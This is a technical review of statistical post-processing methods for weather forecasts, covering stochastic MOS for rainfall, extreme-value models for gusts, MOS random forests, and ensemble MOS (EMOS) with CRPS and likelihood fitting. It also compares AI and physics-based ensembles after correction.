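Wong, Maraun and colleagues (2014), in *Stochastic Model Output Statistics for Bias Correcting and Downscaling Precipitation Including Extremes*, used a two-part model to correct rainfall from a regional climate model, which simulates the weather of a limited area on a fairly fine grid. The simulation covered Europe from 1961 to 2000 with grid boxes about 25 km across. Even a perfect climate model at this resolution would give the average rainfall over some 600 km², whereas a gauge measures it at a point. A shower can soak one side of a grid box and miss the other, so part of the variation at the gauge is random given the model's output. Wong and colleagues call their method stochastic because it estimates a distribution for each day, from which users who need a daily series can draw random amounts.

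They fitted it separately for winter and summer at nine gauges, one in each of the United Kingdom's precipitation regions. The only predictor, $x$, was the simulated rainfall, averaged over a three-by-three block of grid boxes because the model often puts rain in slightly the wrong place. A logistic equation gives the chance of a wet day, defined as one with more than 1 mm of rain. Because the gamma distribution starts at zero, they subtracted 1 mm from every wet-day amount before fitting and added it back afterwards.

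The upper tail of a gamma distribution is usually too thin for extreme rainfall. For large amounts, Wong and colleagues therefore added a generalised Pareto distribution, with density

$$g(r)=\frac1\sigma\left(1+\frac{\xi r}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi-1}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and a positive $\xi$ makes the tail heavy. Suppose that rain on wet days averages 5 mm. A gamma distribution with shape 1 gives a 13.5% chance of more than 10 mm, and a generalised Pareto distribution with the same mean and $\xi=0.2$ gives 13.2%. For more than 50 mm, the chances are 0.005% and 0.19%, a ratio of about 40. The two curves are almost indistinguishable in the range where most of the data lie, which makes it hard to choose between them from a short record.

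The combined density changes gradually from the gamma density $f$ to the Pareto density $g$ as the amount $r$ increases:

$$l(r)=c\,\big\{[1-w(r)]\,f(r)+w(r)\,g(r)\big\},\qquad w(r)=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{r-m}{\tau}$$

The weight $w$ is one half at $r=m$ and changes abruptly when $\tau$ is small. The constant $c$ makes the total probability 1. Using a varying weight avoids having to pick a fixed threshold at which extremes begin.

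The distribution has six parameters. In an ordinary generalised linear model, the predictors determine only the mean. A vector generalised linear model gives each parameter its own linear formula:

$$\lambda=\lambda_0+\lambda_1x,\quad \gamma=\gamma_0+\gamma_1x,\quad \sigma=\sigma_0+\sigma_1x,\quad m=m_0+m_1x,\quad \xi=\xi_0,\quad \tau=\tau_0$$

The gamma distribution has shape $\gamma$ and rate $\lambda$, so its mean is $\gamma/\lambda$. When the model simulates more rain, the distribution's shape can therefore change as well as its mean. Wong and colleagues kept $\xi$ constant because only the few most extreme days determine it, and a slope estimated from so few days would be little more than noise.

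The study used straight-line formulas instead of a log link because an early version with exponential formulas produced unrealistically high rainfall when the simulated rainfall was high. In the constructed example, if the second equation were $\ln\mu=0.7+0.07f$, the mean for a forecast of 25 mm would still be 11.6 mm, but the mean for a forecast of 100 mm would rise from 67 mm to more than 2,200 mm. Straight-line formulas could in principle make a parameter negative, but this did not happen in the study.

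The amounts alone required ten coefficients, which risked overfitting, so Wong and colleagues removed slopes one at a time for as long as this lowered the Akaike information criterion, $-2\ln L+2K$, where $L$ is the likelihood and $K$ the number of coefficients. An extra coefficient is therefore kept only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. In winter, a gamma distribution without the Pareto tail gave a lower value of the criterion at all but one gauge, while in summer the distribution with the tail did better at most gauges. This is probably because extreme winter rain tends to come from large weather systems that the model simulates well, and extreme summer rain from showers smaller than a grid box.

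They validated the equations by fitting them to 30 seasons and testing them on the other ten, and did this four times. They scored each forecast quantile (the amount that rainfall should stay below with a given probability) with an asymmetric penalty. For the 90% quantile, each millimetre by which the observation exceeds the forecast adds 0.9 to the penalty, and each millimetre by which it falls below the forecast adds 0.1. The table gives the average improvement over climatology at the nine gauges.

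| | Wet or dry (Brier score) | 50% quantile | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 19% | 14% | 20% | 18% | 16% | 13% |
| Summer | 15% | 6% | 15% | 16% | 15% | 12% |

The figure for the summer median is low partly because the median is often zero in summer, when climatology also gets it right. These figures are averages, and the improvement varied widely between places. For wet or dry days in winter, it ranged from 12% at Balmoral, in eastern Scotland, to 38% at Kinlochewe, in the north-west.

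The Pareto tail changed these scores by at most 2% on average, and in winter it made the 98% quantile slightly worse. But in plots of the fit at Cambridge, the gamma distribution alone clearly underestimated the 99th percentile, while the mixture did not. The extra coefficients seem to have removed a bias but added about as much noise. The mixture also took hours to fit at each gauge, compared with less than a second for the gamma distribution. The simple two-part model is therefore enough for ordinary heavy rain. The main reason to use the mixture is to forecast rarer amounts, which the quantile scores hardly test.

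### Why the days have to match

A weather forecast starts from the observed atmosphere, so developers can pair it with the observation for the same date. A free-running climate model produces its own sequence of weather, so its weather for 12 January 1975 doesn't correspond to the real weather that day. Simulated and observed daily rainfall are therefore practically uncorrelated, and a regression of observed on simulated rainfall would give the climatological distribution every day.

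Climate researchers usually avoid this problem by comparing long-term distributions. In quantile mapping, for instance, they replace a simulated amount at the model's 90th percentile with the gauge's 90th percentile. The corrected distribution matches the observed one almost perfectly on the data used for fitting, even if the model has no skill. The method also assumes that the grid box value determines all the variation at the gauge. The corrected series for two gauges in the same box therefore always have their extremes on the same day, which can greatly exaggerate the area of a flood-producing storm.

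To make the simulated days match the observed ones, Wong and colleagues used a simulation that took the weather at its edges from a reanalysis. The model still developed its own weather in the interior, and the equations had skill only in some regions. The team therefore chose a run with spectral nudging, which continually pulls the large-scale upper winds towards the reanalysis throughout the area.

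Eden, Widmann and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of GCM- and RCM-simulated precipitation following stochastic postprocessing*, tested the effect of matching at 465 British stations, using the logistic equation and the gamma distribution without the Pareto tail. They compared the nudged simulation with one from another regional model that followed the reanalysis only at its edges. Along the west coast in winter, the two did about equally well because weather there arrives from the Atlantic and has had little time to drift from the reanalysis. In central and eastern areas, the Brier skill score was about 0.1 higher with nudging, and in summer nudging helped everywhere.

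Eden and colleagues also applied the equations to a global model with grid boxes of roughly 200 by 150 km. This model generally scored better than the nudged regional model, especially in southern, central and eastern areas in winter, and did slightly worse only in northern Scotland. As they acknowledge, the regional model's days probably matched the real ones less closely, because its nudging affected only the upper winds, whereas the global model's temperature and circulation followed the reanalysis at all levels. The scores therefore do not show that coarse models simulate rain better, but they do show that statistical correction can recover much of the local detail that researchers run regional models to obtain.

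Once fitted, the equations can correct simulations of a future climate, but only for the regional model's own errors. If the global model that drives it simulates too many storms moving towards Britain, the corrected rainfall will still contain that error. The method also assumes that the relation between simulated and local rain stays the same as the climate warms.

### Extreme-value distributions for gusts

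Gusts need a different family. A weather station's hourly gust is the highest of 3,600 one-second wind speeds, and extreme-value theory says that the maximum of many values tends, under fairly general conditions, towards the generalised extreme-value (GEV) distribution:

$$P(y\le q)=\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{q-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

Here $\mu$ is a location parameter rather than the mean, $\sigma$ sets the spread, and $\xi$ sets the shape of the upper tail. A constructed example with $\mu=10$ m/s and $\sigma=3$ m/s shows how much depends on $\xi$:

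| Shape $\xi$ | Chance of a gust above 20 m/s | Above 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.7% | 0.002% |
| 0 | 3.5% | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 0.6% |

With a negative $\xi$ the distribution has an upper limit, which is 40 m/s in the first row.

*Improving Predictions of Convective Storm Wind Gusts through Statistical Post-Processing* (Leclerc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) uses this distribution to forecast gusts in Switzerland up to three days ahead. The predictors come from Pangu-Weather, a neural network that was trained on 43 years of reanalysis and produces global forecasts on a 0.25° grid without solving the equations of the atmosphere. Pangu-Weather forecasts wind, temperature, humidity and pressure, but not gusts or rain, and its grid is too coarse to resolve individual thunderstorms. The statistical model must therefore estimate gusts from the wider conditions in which storms form.

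Leclerc and colleagues grouped 128 stations into five clusters by the correlation of their gusts and rainfall. The algorithm knew nothing about location, but the clusters turned out to be compact regions, such as the western Alps and the northern plains. For each cluster and lead time, they fitted

$$\mu=b_0+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_J(x_J),\qquad \ln\sigma=c_0+h_1(x_1)+\dots+h_J(x_J)$$

with a constant $\xi$ between −0.5 and 1. With 33 lead times and five clusters, this made 165 models.

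This is a vector generalised linear model if each function is a straight line, and a vector generalised additive model if the functions are smooth curves. The curves are usually splines, chains of short polynomials that join without kinks. A spline can be written as a weighted sum of fixed functions, $f(x)=\sum_k a_kB_k(x)$, so the equation remains linear in its coefficients. Unlike Glahn and Lowry's sets of binary predictors, a spline has no jumps. A spline with too much freedom will follow chance patterns in the data, so Leclerc and colleagues allowed each curve only three degrees of freedom. Additive models are also used for yes-or-no events. The European Severe Storms Laboratory is developing additive logistic regressions for large hail, tornadoes and severe gusts, as Pucik, Battaglioli and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of developing AR-CHaMo for severe convective wind gust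 forecasting*.

Leclerc and colleagues used the faster linear version to choose the predictors by forward selection. The first four chosen were the wind at 10 m, the temperature at 2 m, the height of the 500-millibar surface and the wind at about 1.5 km. Measures of thunderstorm potential were not among them, perhaps because they are better at indicating whether a storm will form than how strong its gusts will be.

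They fitted the models to April–October forecasts from 2016 to 2020 and tested them on days in 2021 when a thunderstorm occurred over Switzerland. Their score is a rescaled CRPS on which 0 means no better than the cluster's climatology and 1 means a perfect forecast of how gusts varied across the cluster's stations in that hour. The additive model scored 0.26 when it used predictors interpolated to each station, and 0.41 when it used cluster averages and forecast one distribution for the whole cluster. Averaging probably helped because Pangu-Weather has little accurate detail at the scale of a single station. The drawback is that every station in a cluster gets the same forecast.

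### Additive models against neural networks

Leclerc and colleagues also trained three neural networks to produce the same GEV parameters from the same four variables. On average, the networks scored 27% better than the additive model. A convolutional network, which detects spatial patterns in whole maps of Switzerland, did best. The gap was widest for strong winds. The additive model's score was 69% lower in moderate to extreme winds than in light winds, while the convolutional network's was 29% lower.

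The networks' ability to represent complicated relationships explains only part of this gap. The additive model received four averages for one cluster, while the networks received maps or values from all 128 stations. One network also covered every lead time, so it could learn from far more cases than any of the 165 separate models. Leclerc and colleagues also trained the networks to minimise the CRPS, the same score they used for evaluation, but fitted the additive model by maximum likelihood.

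All the models beat the raw gust forecasts of ICON, the physical model that MeteoSwiss runs on a 2.2 km grid. The convolutional network's lead was about 0.2 for the first 32 hours and more than 0.3 after that. But this compares corrected forecasts with uncorrected ones, so it is weak evidence about whether Pangu-Weather or ICON is the better source of predictors. Testing that would require fitting the same equations to both. Pangu-Weather also started from a reanalysis, which forecasters do not have in real time, although earlier research suggests that this matters little. A bigger obstacle to practical use is that the test included only days with thunderstorms, which forecasters cannot identify for certain in advance.

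A second experiment gives clearer evidence that Pangu-Weather adds information. Leclerc and colleagues refitted the models using the weather at the start of the forecast, as in the classical method. The refitted additive model was no better than climatology beyond six hours. Using Pangu-Weather's forecasts instead of the starting weather improved the neural networks' score by 44% in the first six hours and by 215% after the first day.

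In Germany, Primo and colleagues compared neural networks with ModelMIX, the weather service's linear and logistic MOS, for forecasting gusts above 12.9 m/s at 170 stations in 2020. Both used the same ensemble. The networks had better Brier scores except in the first few hours, when ModelMIX benefited from the latest gust observations. A network that also used those observations was slightly better in those hours too. The networks' advantage came mainly from better distinguishing windy situations from calm ones, rather than from more reliable probabilities.

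### Coefficients that depend on the weather

Like ordinary MOS equations, additive models account for combinations of predictors only if developers include them. A weather model's rain forecasts may be reliable ahead of a front but far too wet on hot afternoons. Adding a curve for temperature does not change the slope for forecast rain. With dozens of weather variables, developers seldom know which combinations matter.

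Muschinski, Mayr and colleagues (2023), in *Robust weather-adaptive post-processing using model output statistics random forests*, let an algorithm find them. They start with a simple MOS equation for daily rainfall:

$$\mu=\beta_0+\beta_1x,\qquad \ln\sigma=\gamma_0$$

Here $x$ is the ensemble's mean rainfall forecast, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ belong to a normal distribution whose probability below zero counts as the chance of a dry day. Both forecasts and observations are raised to the power 1/1.6 to make them less skewed. The algorithm then grows a decision tree that divides past days into groups with different coefficients:

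1. Fit the equation to all the days.
2. Test whether its errors depend on any of the other weather variables, such as temperature or humidity.
3. If they do, take the variable with the strongest evidence and try every possible cut-off. Keep the one for which two separate equations give the highest total likelihood.
4. Repeat the procedure within each group until no variable passes the test or the group is too small.

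The test in step 2 uses the derivatives of each day's log-likelihood with respect to the three coefficients. For a normal distribution, these are proportional to the error, the error times $x$, and the amount by which the squared error exceeds its expected value. The algorithm can therefore detect when the bias, slope or uncertainty changes with the weather. It also makes the test stricter when there are more variables to try, as Hess did in the German system.

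A tree for Axams, a village near Innsbruck, divided the July days of 24 years into eight groups. One group contained hot days with little cloud water, on which the ensemble members agreed closely about the temperature higher in the atmosphere and the evening's rain. For these days the constant $\beta_0$ was −8.16, low enough to make a dry day likely even when the ensemble forecast some rain. Readers can see such a rule in the tree and judge whether it makes sense.

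Single trees are unstable, because a few different days in the sample can change the first cut-off and everything below it. Their coefficients also jump at each cut-off. Muschinski and colleagues therefore grow a random forest, a large number of trees that each use a random part of the data and consider a random selection of variables at each split. For a new day, each past day gets a weight that depends on how often the trees put the two in the same group:

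$$w_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf 1\{\text{day } i \text{ shares the new day's group in tree } t\}}{\text{size of that group}}$$

If there are two trees, and the new day falls in a group of 20 past days in one and 50 in the other, a past day in both groups gets a weight of 0.035, and one only in the larger group gets 0.01. The program then refits the simple equation with these weights. This method weights past days by their resemblance to the day ahead, whereas UMOS weighted past cases by model version.

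Muschinski and colleagues tested the method on July rainfall at 95 stations in and around Tyrol, using American reforecasts with 11 members and 80 candidate variables. They fitted it to data from 1985–2008 and scored it on 2009–2012. The reference was an ensemble MOS equation that used only the mean and spread of the rainfall forecasts. The MOS forest had a CRPS at least as good as the reference at every station, and more than 5% better at three quarters of them. Two other kinds of random forest, which have no built-in equation, were up to 5% worse than the reference at some stations. However, one of these, the quantile regression forest, often did slightly better than the MOS forest in the more mountainous west.

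Its main benefit appears with small samples. An ordinary forest needs a lot of data to build up the nearly straight relation between forecast and observed rain from many small steps, whereas the MOS forest starts with that relation. When Muschinski and colleagues cut the training data to three years, or 93 days, the MOS forest was still clearly better than the reference. The median score of one ordinary forest was 10% worse than the reference, and the quantile regression forest did worse than the reference at about half the stations. The MOS forest held up partly because every final group had to contain at least 20 days. A tree grown from 93 days could therefore have at most four groups, which kept the forest close to the simple equation.

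The test does not show how much of the improvement comes from letting the coefficients vary, because the forests could use 80 weather variables while the reference equation had two predictors. A conventional MOS equation with ten screened predictors would have been a stronger benchmark, but Muschinski and colleagues did not include one. Still, the method worked with only 93 cases, which few flexible methods can do. This matters for new stations and after model changes, since archives of model output are still the "perishable commodity" that Glahn and Lowry described in 1972.

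## Ensemble MOS and forecasts of uncertainty

The reference equation in the Tyrolean rainfall test used both the mean and the spread of the ensemble. It is an example of ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), a form of regression in which the spread helps to set the width of the forecast distribution. Researchers also call EMOS nonhomogeneous regression, because the error variance differs from case to case. Its simplest version has only four coefficients, and EMOS has become the usual benchmark for newer ways of correcting ensembles.

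### The same margin of error every day

Ordinary MOS also provides an estimate of uncertainty, although weather services seldom published it. The variance of its errors is about $s_y^2(1-R^2)$, where $s_y$ is the predictand's standard deviation and $R^2$ the equation's reduction of variance, both in the development sample. For temperatures with a standard deviation of 5 °C and a reduction of variance of 80%, the typical error is 2.24 °C. If the errors are normally distributed, the temperature should fall within 3.7 °C of the forecast 90% of the time. The margin is the same every day. (Strictly, it widens as the predictors move away from their averages, because the coefficients are uncertain. With 300 cases and one predictor, a forecast two standard deviations from the average has a margin less than 1% wider.)

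Glahn, Peroutka and colleagues (2009) tested how well this works in *MOS Uncertainty Estimates in an Ensemble Framework*. They fitted temperature equations for 1,650 American stations to two cool seasons of forecasts from an 11-member global ensemble, and kept a third season for testing. Their simplest version used only the ensemble's control run and put a normal distribution around each MOS forecast, with the variance taken from the regression.

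To check the calibration, they found the probability that each forecast gave to temperatures at or below the one observed. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of these probabilities lie below 0.1, half lie below 0.5, and so on. For the raw ensemble, the observed and expected frequencies differed by more than 45 percentage points in places, because the members were too close together and too cold. The differences were generally below 3 points for the simple MOS distributions, though these were checked on the same data used to fit them.

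Glahn and colleagues then tried to use all the members. They fitted equations to the ensemble mean, applied them to each member, put a normal curve around each of the 11 results and averaged the curves. Unlike a single normal distribution, the average can be lopsided or have two peaks. It was also too wide, because the regression variance already covers the errors of the whole forecast and averaging the curves added the differences between members. To narrow it, they defined its total width as the range of the corrected members plus three standard deviations at each end, then subtracted half of the members' range. If the corrected members span 4 °C and each curve has a standard deviation of 2 °C, the total width falls from 16 to 14 °C.

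When this final version was tested on the third season, the observed frequencies were within about 1 percentage point of the forecast probabilities at two, five and seven days ahead. The test was demanding because the ensemble's method of creating its starting conditions had changed since the development seasons. However, the individual members contributed little. The final version's CRPS was only slightly better than that of a single normal distribution around the corrected ensemble mean. For the first three days, the control run alone did slightly better than all 11 members together, probably because it had a finer grid, but at eight days its mean absolute error was up to 0.5 °F (0.3 °C) larger. Glahn and colleagues wondered whether the regression's mean and standard deviation already contained all the useful information.

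A forecast can be well calibrated over a season and still give the wrong margin of error on individual days. Suppose the forecast error has a standard deviation of 1 °C on half of all days and 3 °C on the other half. A constant standard deviation of 2.24 °C matches the overall spread. The resulting 90% range contains the temperature on almost all of the easy days and 78% of the difficult ones. Overall coverage is 89%, so a check on all days together would find almost nothing wrong.

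### The ensemble MOS equation

To let the margin vary, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, gave the variance its own equation. If the members forecast $f_1,\dots,f_m$ and the variance of these forecasts is $S^2$, the distribution of the observation $y$ is

$$y\sim N\big(a+b_1f_1+\dots+b_mf_m,\;\; c+dS^2\big)$$

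The first part is ordinary multiple regression. The constant $a$ removes bias, and each $b$ is the weight of one member. A member gets a large weight if its past forecasts were accurate and contained information that the other members lacked. Separate weights suit an ensemble whose members come from different sources. In an ensemble like ECMWF's, where the perturbed members are interchangeable, developers give them all the same weight, so the predictive mean is $a+b\bar f$, where $\bar f$ is the ensemble mean.

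The coefficient $c$ is the variance that remains when all members agree, for instance because they share the same flaws. The coefficient $d$ converts the ensemble variance into error variance. In a large and perfectly calibrated ensemble, $c$ would be 0 and $d$ would be 1. If the spread is unrelated to the size of the error, the fitted $d$ should be close to 0, which leaves a regression with constant variance.

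Neither $c$ nor $d$ may be negative. If $c$ were negative, the variance would be negative on days when the members agreed closely. If $d$ were negative, the variance would shrink as the members moved further apart, and would fall below zero if the spread were large enough. Gneiting and colleagues kept $d$ from being negative by writing it as $\delta^2$ and optimising over $\delta$. They found that $c$ stayed positive without a constraint.

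To see what the second equation adds, suppose the fitted mean is $-0.7+0.9\bar f$ and the fitted variance is $1+2S^2$. If the five members of an ensemble average 3 °C on each of two nights, the corrected forecast is 2 °C both times.

| Members (°C) | $S^2$ | Standard deviation of the forecast (°C) | 90% range (°C) | Chance of frost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2, 3.4 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.2 to 3.8 | 3% |
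| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.5 | 2.45 | −2.0 to 6.0 | 21% |

No member is below freezing on either night, so counting members would give a zero chance of frost. If the two kinds of night were equally common, a regression with constant variance would give a 15% chance on both. The EMOS probabilities would be much more useful to a fruit grower deciding whether to protect an orchard.

The average score would improve far less. If the EMOS distributions are exactly right, their average CRPS over the two kinds of night is 1.00 °C, compared with 1.04 °C for distributions with a constant variance. Using the spread lowers the score by only 4%, even though the standard deviation more than doubles from one kind of night to the other. Glahn and colleagues also noticed that the CRPS seemed much more sensitive to the centre of a distribution than to its width.

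### Fitting by CRPS or by likelihood

Least squares cannot determine $c$ and $d$, because the squared error depends only on the mean. Maximum likelihood can. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it minimises the average of the logarithmic score

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\tfrac12z^2,\qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Gneiting and colleagues chose to minimise the average CRPS over the training data instead. They could do this efficiently because the integral in its definition has an exact solution for the normal distribution:

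$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right]$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. There is no formula for the best coefficients, so a computer searches for them step by step from a starting guess, and it may settle on a solution that is not the best overall.

The two scores treat large errors differently, as their values for $\sigma=1$ show.

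| Error, in standard deviations | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 3.44 | 8.92 |

For large errors, the CRPS grows in proportion to the error and the logarithmic score in proportion to its square. A few very bad forecasts can therefore lead maximum likelihood estimation to widen every forecast distribution. In the first test of EMOS, intervals meant to contain 66.7% of the observed temperatures contained 72.7% with maximum likelihood and 68.6% with minimum CRPS estimation. The minimum CRPS intervals were also 8% narrower. The CRPS differed little, at 1.615 °C with maximum likelihood and 1.606 °C with minimum CRPS estimation.

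Many meteorologists adopted minimum CRPS as a result, but later work found that the problem came more from the assumed distribution than from maximum likelihood. In *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) compared the two methods on ECMWF temperature forecasts for 11 places in central Europe, up to four days ahead. With a normal distribution, maximum likelihood made the forecasts too wide in the middle. Minimum CRPS made them narrower, but too many observations then fell in the extreme tails. When they replaced the normal distribution with Student's t, which allows more large errors, the two methods gave almost the same forecasts. The t distribution also had a better CRPS than the normal distribution in at least 80% of the 311 combinations of place and lead time, whichever fitting method they used.

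In simulations where the fit used the true distribution, maximum likelihood estimated the coefficients slightly more precisely than minimum CRPS. A clear disagreement between the two fits therefore suggests that the assumed distribution has the wrong shape. Minimum CRPS reduces the resulting errors in the middle of the distribution but does not correct the tails, which matter most for warnings.

### The first test, in the Pacific Northwest

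Gneiting and colleagues tested EMOS on 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure and surface temperature over the north-western United States and British Columbia. The forecasts came from the University of Washington's ensemble, which had five runs of the same regional model, started from different weather centres' estimates of the current state of the atmosphere. Each day, the researchers fitted the coefficients to the 40 most recent days of data. They had tried windows of 19 to 62 days for pressure. Errors fell sharply as the window lengthened to about 30 days and rose slowly beyond 45, presumably because the biases changed with the season.

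The test covered 39 days between 24 April and 30 June 2000. If a five-member ensemble is calibrated, the observation is equally likely to fall in any of the six intervals below, between and above the members. It should therefore lie within their range four times out of six, and the table compares all forecasts against this rate. The "corrected members" are the five forecasts after each has been adjusted by its own linear regression.

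| | Typical error of the mean | Observations inside the 66.7% interval | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure (mb), raw ensemble | 2.73 | 54% | 1.61 |
| Pressure, corrected members | 2.69 | 41% | 1.66 |
| Pressure, EMOS | 2.48 | 66% | 1.39 |
| Temperature (°C), raw ensemble | 3.18 | 29% | 2.07 |
| Temperature, corrected members | 2.95 | 31% | 1.89 |
| Temperature, EMOS | 2.91 | 69% | 1.61 |

Correcting each ensemble member separately pulled the members closer together, which made the ensemble even more overconfident for pressure. For temperature, EMOS hardly improved the mean beyond what this correction had achieved, and its advantage came from intervals more than twice as wide. For pressure, the intervals were only moderately wider on average, and in 28% of cases they were narrower than the range of the raw members.

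Giving each member its own weight also contributed, as scores were up to 7% worse when all members had to share one weight. Some of the separate weights were negative, which would mean that a higher pressure forecast from one member lowers the corrected forecast. Three members started from the same centre's data and were so alike that the regression could not separate their effects. Removing members with negative weights gave equally good scores.

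The test does not establish that the daily spread was useful, because Gneiting and colleagues did not score a regression with constant variance, which would have isolated the spread's effect. For pressure, the fitted $d$ was also close to zero on most days, so EMOS was effectively a regression with nearly constant variance, updated daily. In the version without negative weights, $d$ was mostly above zero, yet the CRPS was again 1.39. The results are strong evidence for widening an overconfident ensemble. In the constructed example, a very informative spread improved the CRPS by 4%, so 39 days in one region were probably too few to measure any benefit from the daily spread.

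### Two equations instead of one

EMOS has a second equation, for the variance, so its forecasts for the two nights in the example above can have the same mean but different widths. In an ordinary generalised linear model, two days with the same expected value must have the same uncertainty.

Gebetsberger and colleagues class EMOS as distributional regression, in which any parameter of the forecast distribution can have its own equation, as in the models for British rainfall and Swiss gusts. The German weather service's Ensemble-MOS is a different system, but it also has a second equation for the size of the error. In 2005 Gneiting and colleagues described generalised linear models as a largely unexplored way to extend EMOS to rain and cloud.

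Wind speed was one of the first extensions. Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2010), in *Probabilistic forecasts of wind speed*, applied EMOS to 48-hour forecasts of maximum wind from the University of Washington ensemble, and report calibrated forecasts that clearly improved on the raw ensemble and on climatology. Later studies that follow their method use a normal distribution truncated at zero. It removes the part of the curve below zero and scales up the rest so that the total probability is 1:

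$$f(y)=\frac{\varphi\big((y-\mu)/\sigma\big)}{\sigma\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)},\qquad y\ge 0$$

If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 2 m/s, an untruncated normal distribution gives a 16% chance of a negative wind speed. Truncation redistributes this probability over the non-negative speeds, which raises the mean to 2.6 m/s, above $\mu$. If $\mu$ is 10 m/s and $\sigma$ is still 2 m/s, truncation makes no noticeable difference.

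The truncated normal has a thin upper tail, which can distort the fit when the training data contain extremely high winds. The optimisation may then produce a large negative $\mu$ and a very large $\sigma$, so that only the far upper end of the normal curve remains above zero. That end falls off more slowly than the middle and can fit the extreme winds, but it makes ordinary forecasts much worse. A small penalty on very large coefficients prevents this. Other developers have used log-normal, extreme-value or truncated logistic distributions for wind.

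### More predictors for German gusts

Four coefficients make EMOS easy to fit, but they also exclude most of what a weather model forecasts. Lerch, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)*, measured the cost of this with the German weather service's 20-member ensemble. Their data set covers 170 stations from December 2010 to June 2023. They forecast gusts 12 hours ahead with a truncated logistic distribution, whose tails are heavier than the normal's, and the equations

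$$\mu=a_0+a_1\bar f,\qquad \ln\sigma=b_0+b_1\ln S$$

The logarithm keeps $\sigma$ positive for any coefficient values, so the coefficients can be fitted without constraints. If $b_1$ is 0.5, doubling the spread widens the forecast distribution by 41%.

They compared this with gradient-boosted EMOS, which can choose from many predictors for both equations. All coefficients start at zero. At each step the program finds the coefficient whose change would improve the fit most and adjusts it slightly. It stops when the Akaike information criterion indicates that further steps would overfit, and predictors it never picked keep a coefficient of zero. Boosting lets each predictor's influence grow gradually instead of refitting the whole equation whenever a predictor enters, as forward screening does.

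In one boosted version, the candidate predictors were the ensemble mean and spread of 55 weather variables. Another added 80 variables that summarised the forecasts over the surrounding area. Lerch and colleagues fitted a separate equation for each station to data up to the end of 2020 and tested it on data from 2021 to 2023. They used a nominal coverage of about 90.5% for all the intervals because a calibrated 20-member ensemble would have that share of observations within its range.

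| | CRPS (m/s) | Average width of the interval (m/s) | Observations inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.120 | 3.9 | 68% |
| EMOS | 0.972 | 6.0 | 92% |
| Boosted EMOS | 0.928 | 5.3 | 89% |
| Boosted EMOS with area variables | 0.878 | 5.0 | 90% |

Basic EMOS improved the CRPS by 13%, and each set of extra predictors improved it by about 5% more. The extra predictors helped most in the mountains and on the coast. At several stations on the North Sea, the first boosted version was no better than basic EMOS, and only the area variables brought an improvement.

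The forecast model changed in February 2021, six weeks into the test period, so nearly all the scores come from equations fitted to older versions. The equations with the most predictors still did best. This is encouraging for the use of long records that mix model versions, although Lerch and colleagues tested only one variable at one lead time and did not compare the result with refitted equations.

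### Places without stations and joint forecasts

EMOS is also the benchmark for places with no observations to fit. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, withheld 30% of a set of German stations and forecast their temperature and wind two days ahead. One approach grouped the remaining stations by their recent forecasts and gave each withheld station the EMOS coefficients of the most similar group. Three kinds of neural network instead learned from all the remaining stations at once. No method was best for every variable, group of stations and measure. Lakatos also averaged the temperature distributions from EMOS and a network. Letting the weights depend on altitude gave a small but statistically significant improvement at the withheld stations.

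A separate EMOS equation for each place and variable does not give the probability that two events will happen together. If two towns each have a 20% chance of frost, the chance of frost in both is 4% if the events are independent and 20% if they always coincide. Researchers therefore add a second step that links the separate distributions, often with a copula, a function that describes how variables depend on each other. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) presents a new method for this step. The first step is still EMOS, with a normal distribution for temperature and a truncated normal for wind.

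### AI and physics-based wind forecasts

Since July 2025 ECMWF has run two global ensembles side by side. One solves the equations of the atmosphere on a grid of about 9 km. The other is a neural network with a grid of about 30 km, which runs ten times faster and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compares the two ensembles' wind forecasts up to 15 days ahead at 9,246 stations worldwide, before and after correction. The study fitted a truncated-normal EMOS equation for each station and lead time to the previous 60 days, because a 30-day window had made the equations unstable beyond day 10. The scores cover 13 September to 30 November 2025.

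Before correction, the physics-based ensemble was better at every lead time, and the AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4% higher. Both did worse than a climatological forecast made from each station's 50 most recent observations. After EMOS, both beat that forecast significantly up to day 11, and most of the difference between them disappeared. The physics-based forecasts remained significantly better only up to day 4 and on day 15. From day 5 to day 12 the AI forecasts were slightly better, but by less than the statistical uncertainty.

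Much of the original gap therefore seems to have been systematic local error, which tends to be larger on a coarser grid and which regression can remove. Müller's comparison of grid spacings in central Europe suggested the same. Ranking models by their raw forecasts at stations can be a poor guide to which will be more useful after correction.

Kocsis and Baran also tried quantile regression, which estimates each percentile separately and assumes no particular distribution. EMOS had the better CRPS up to day 7, and the difference was significant for the first three or four days. Quantile regression was better calibrated overall. It forecast the 5th and 10th percentiles better throughout, and the 95th percentile better after the first week, when the fixed shape of the truncated normal limited EMOS. The comparison also reflects a difference in training data, because quantile regression has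 too many coefficients to fit from 60 days at one station, so Kocsis and Baran fitted it to groups of similar stations.

The scores cover less than three months, and ECMWF upgraded both models in May 2026, so the ranking may already have changed. Having only sixty days of data also limited the study to methods with few coefficients.

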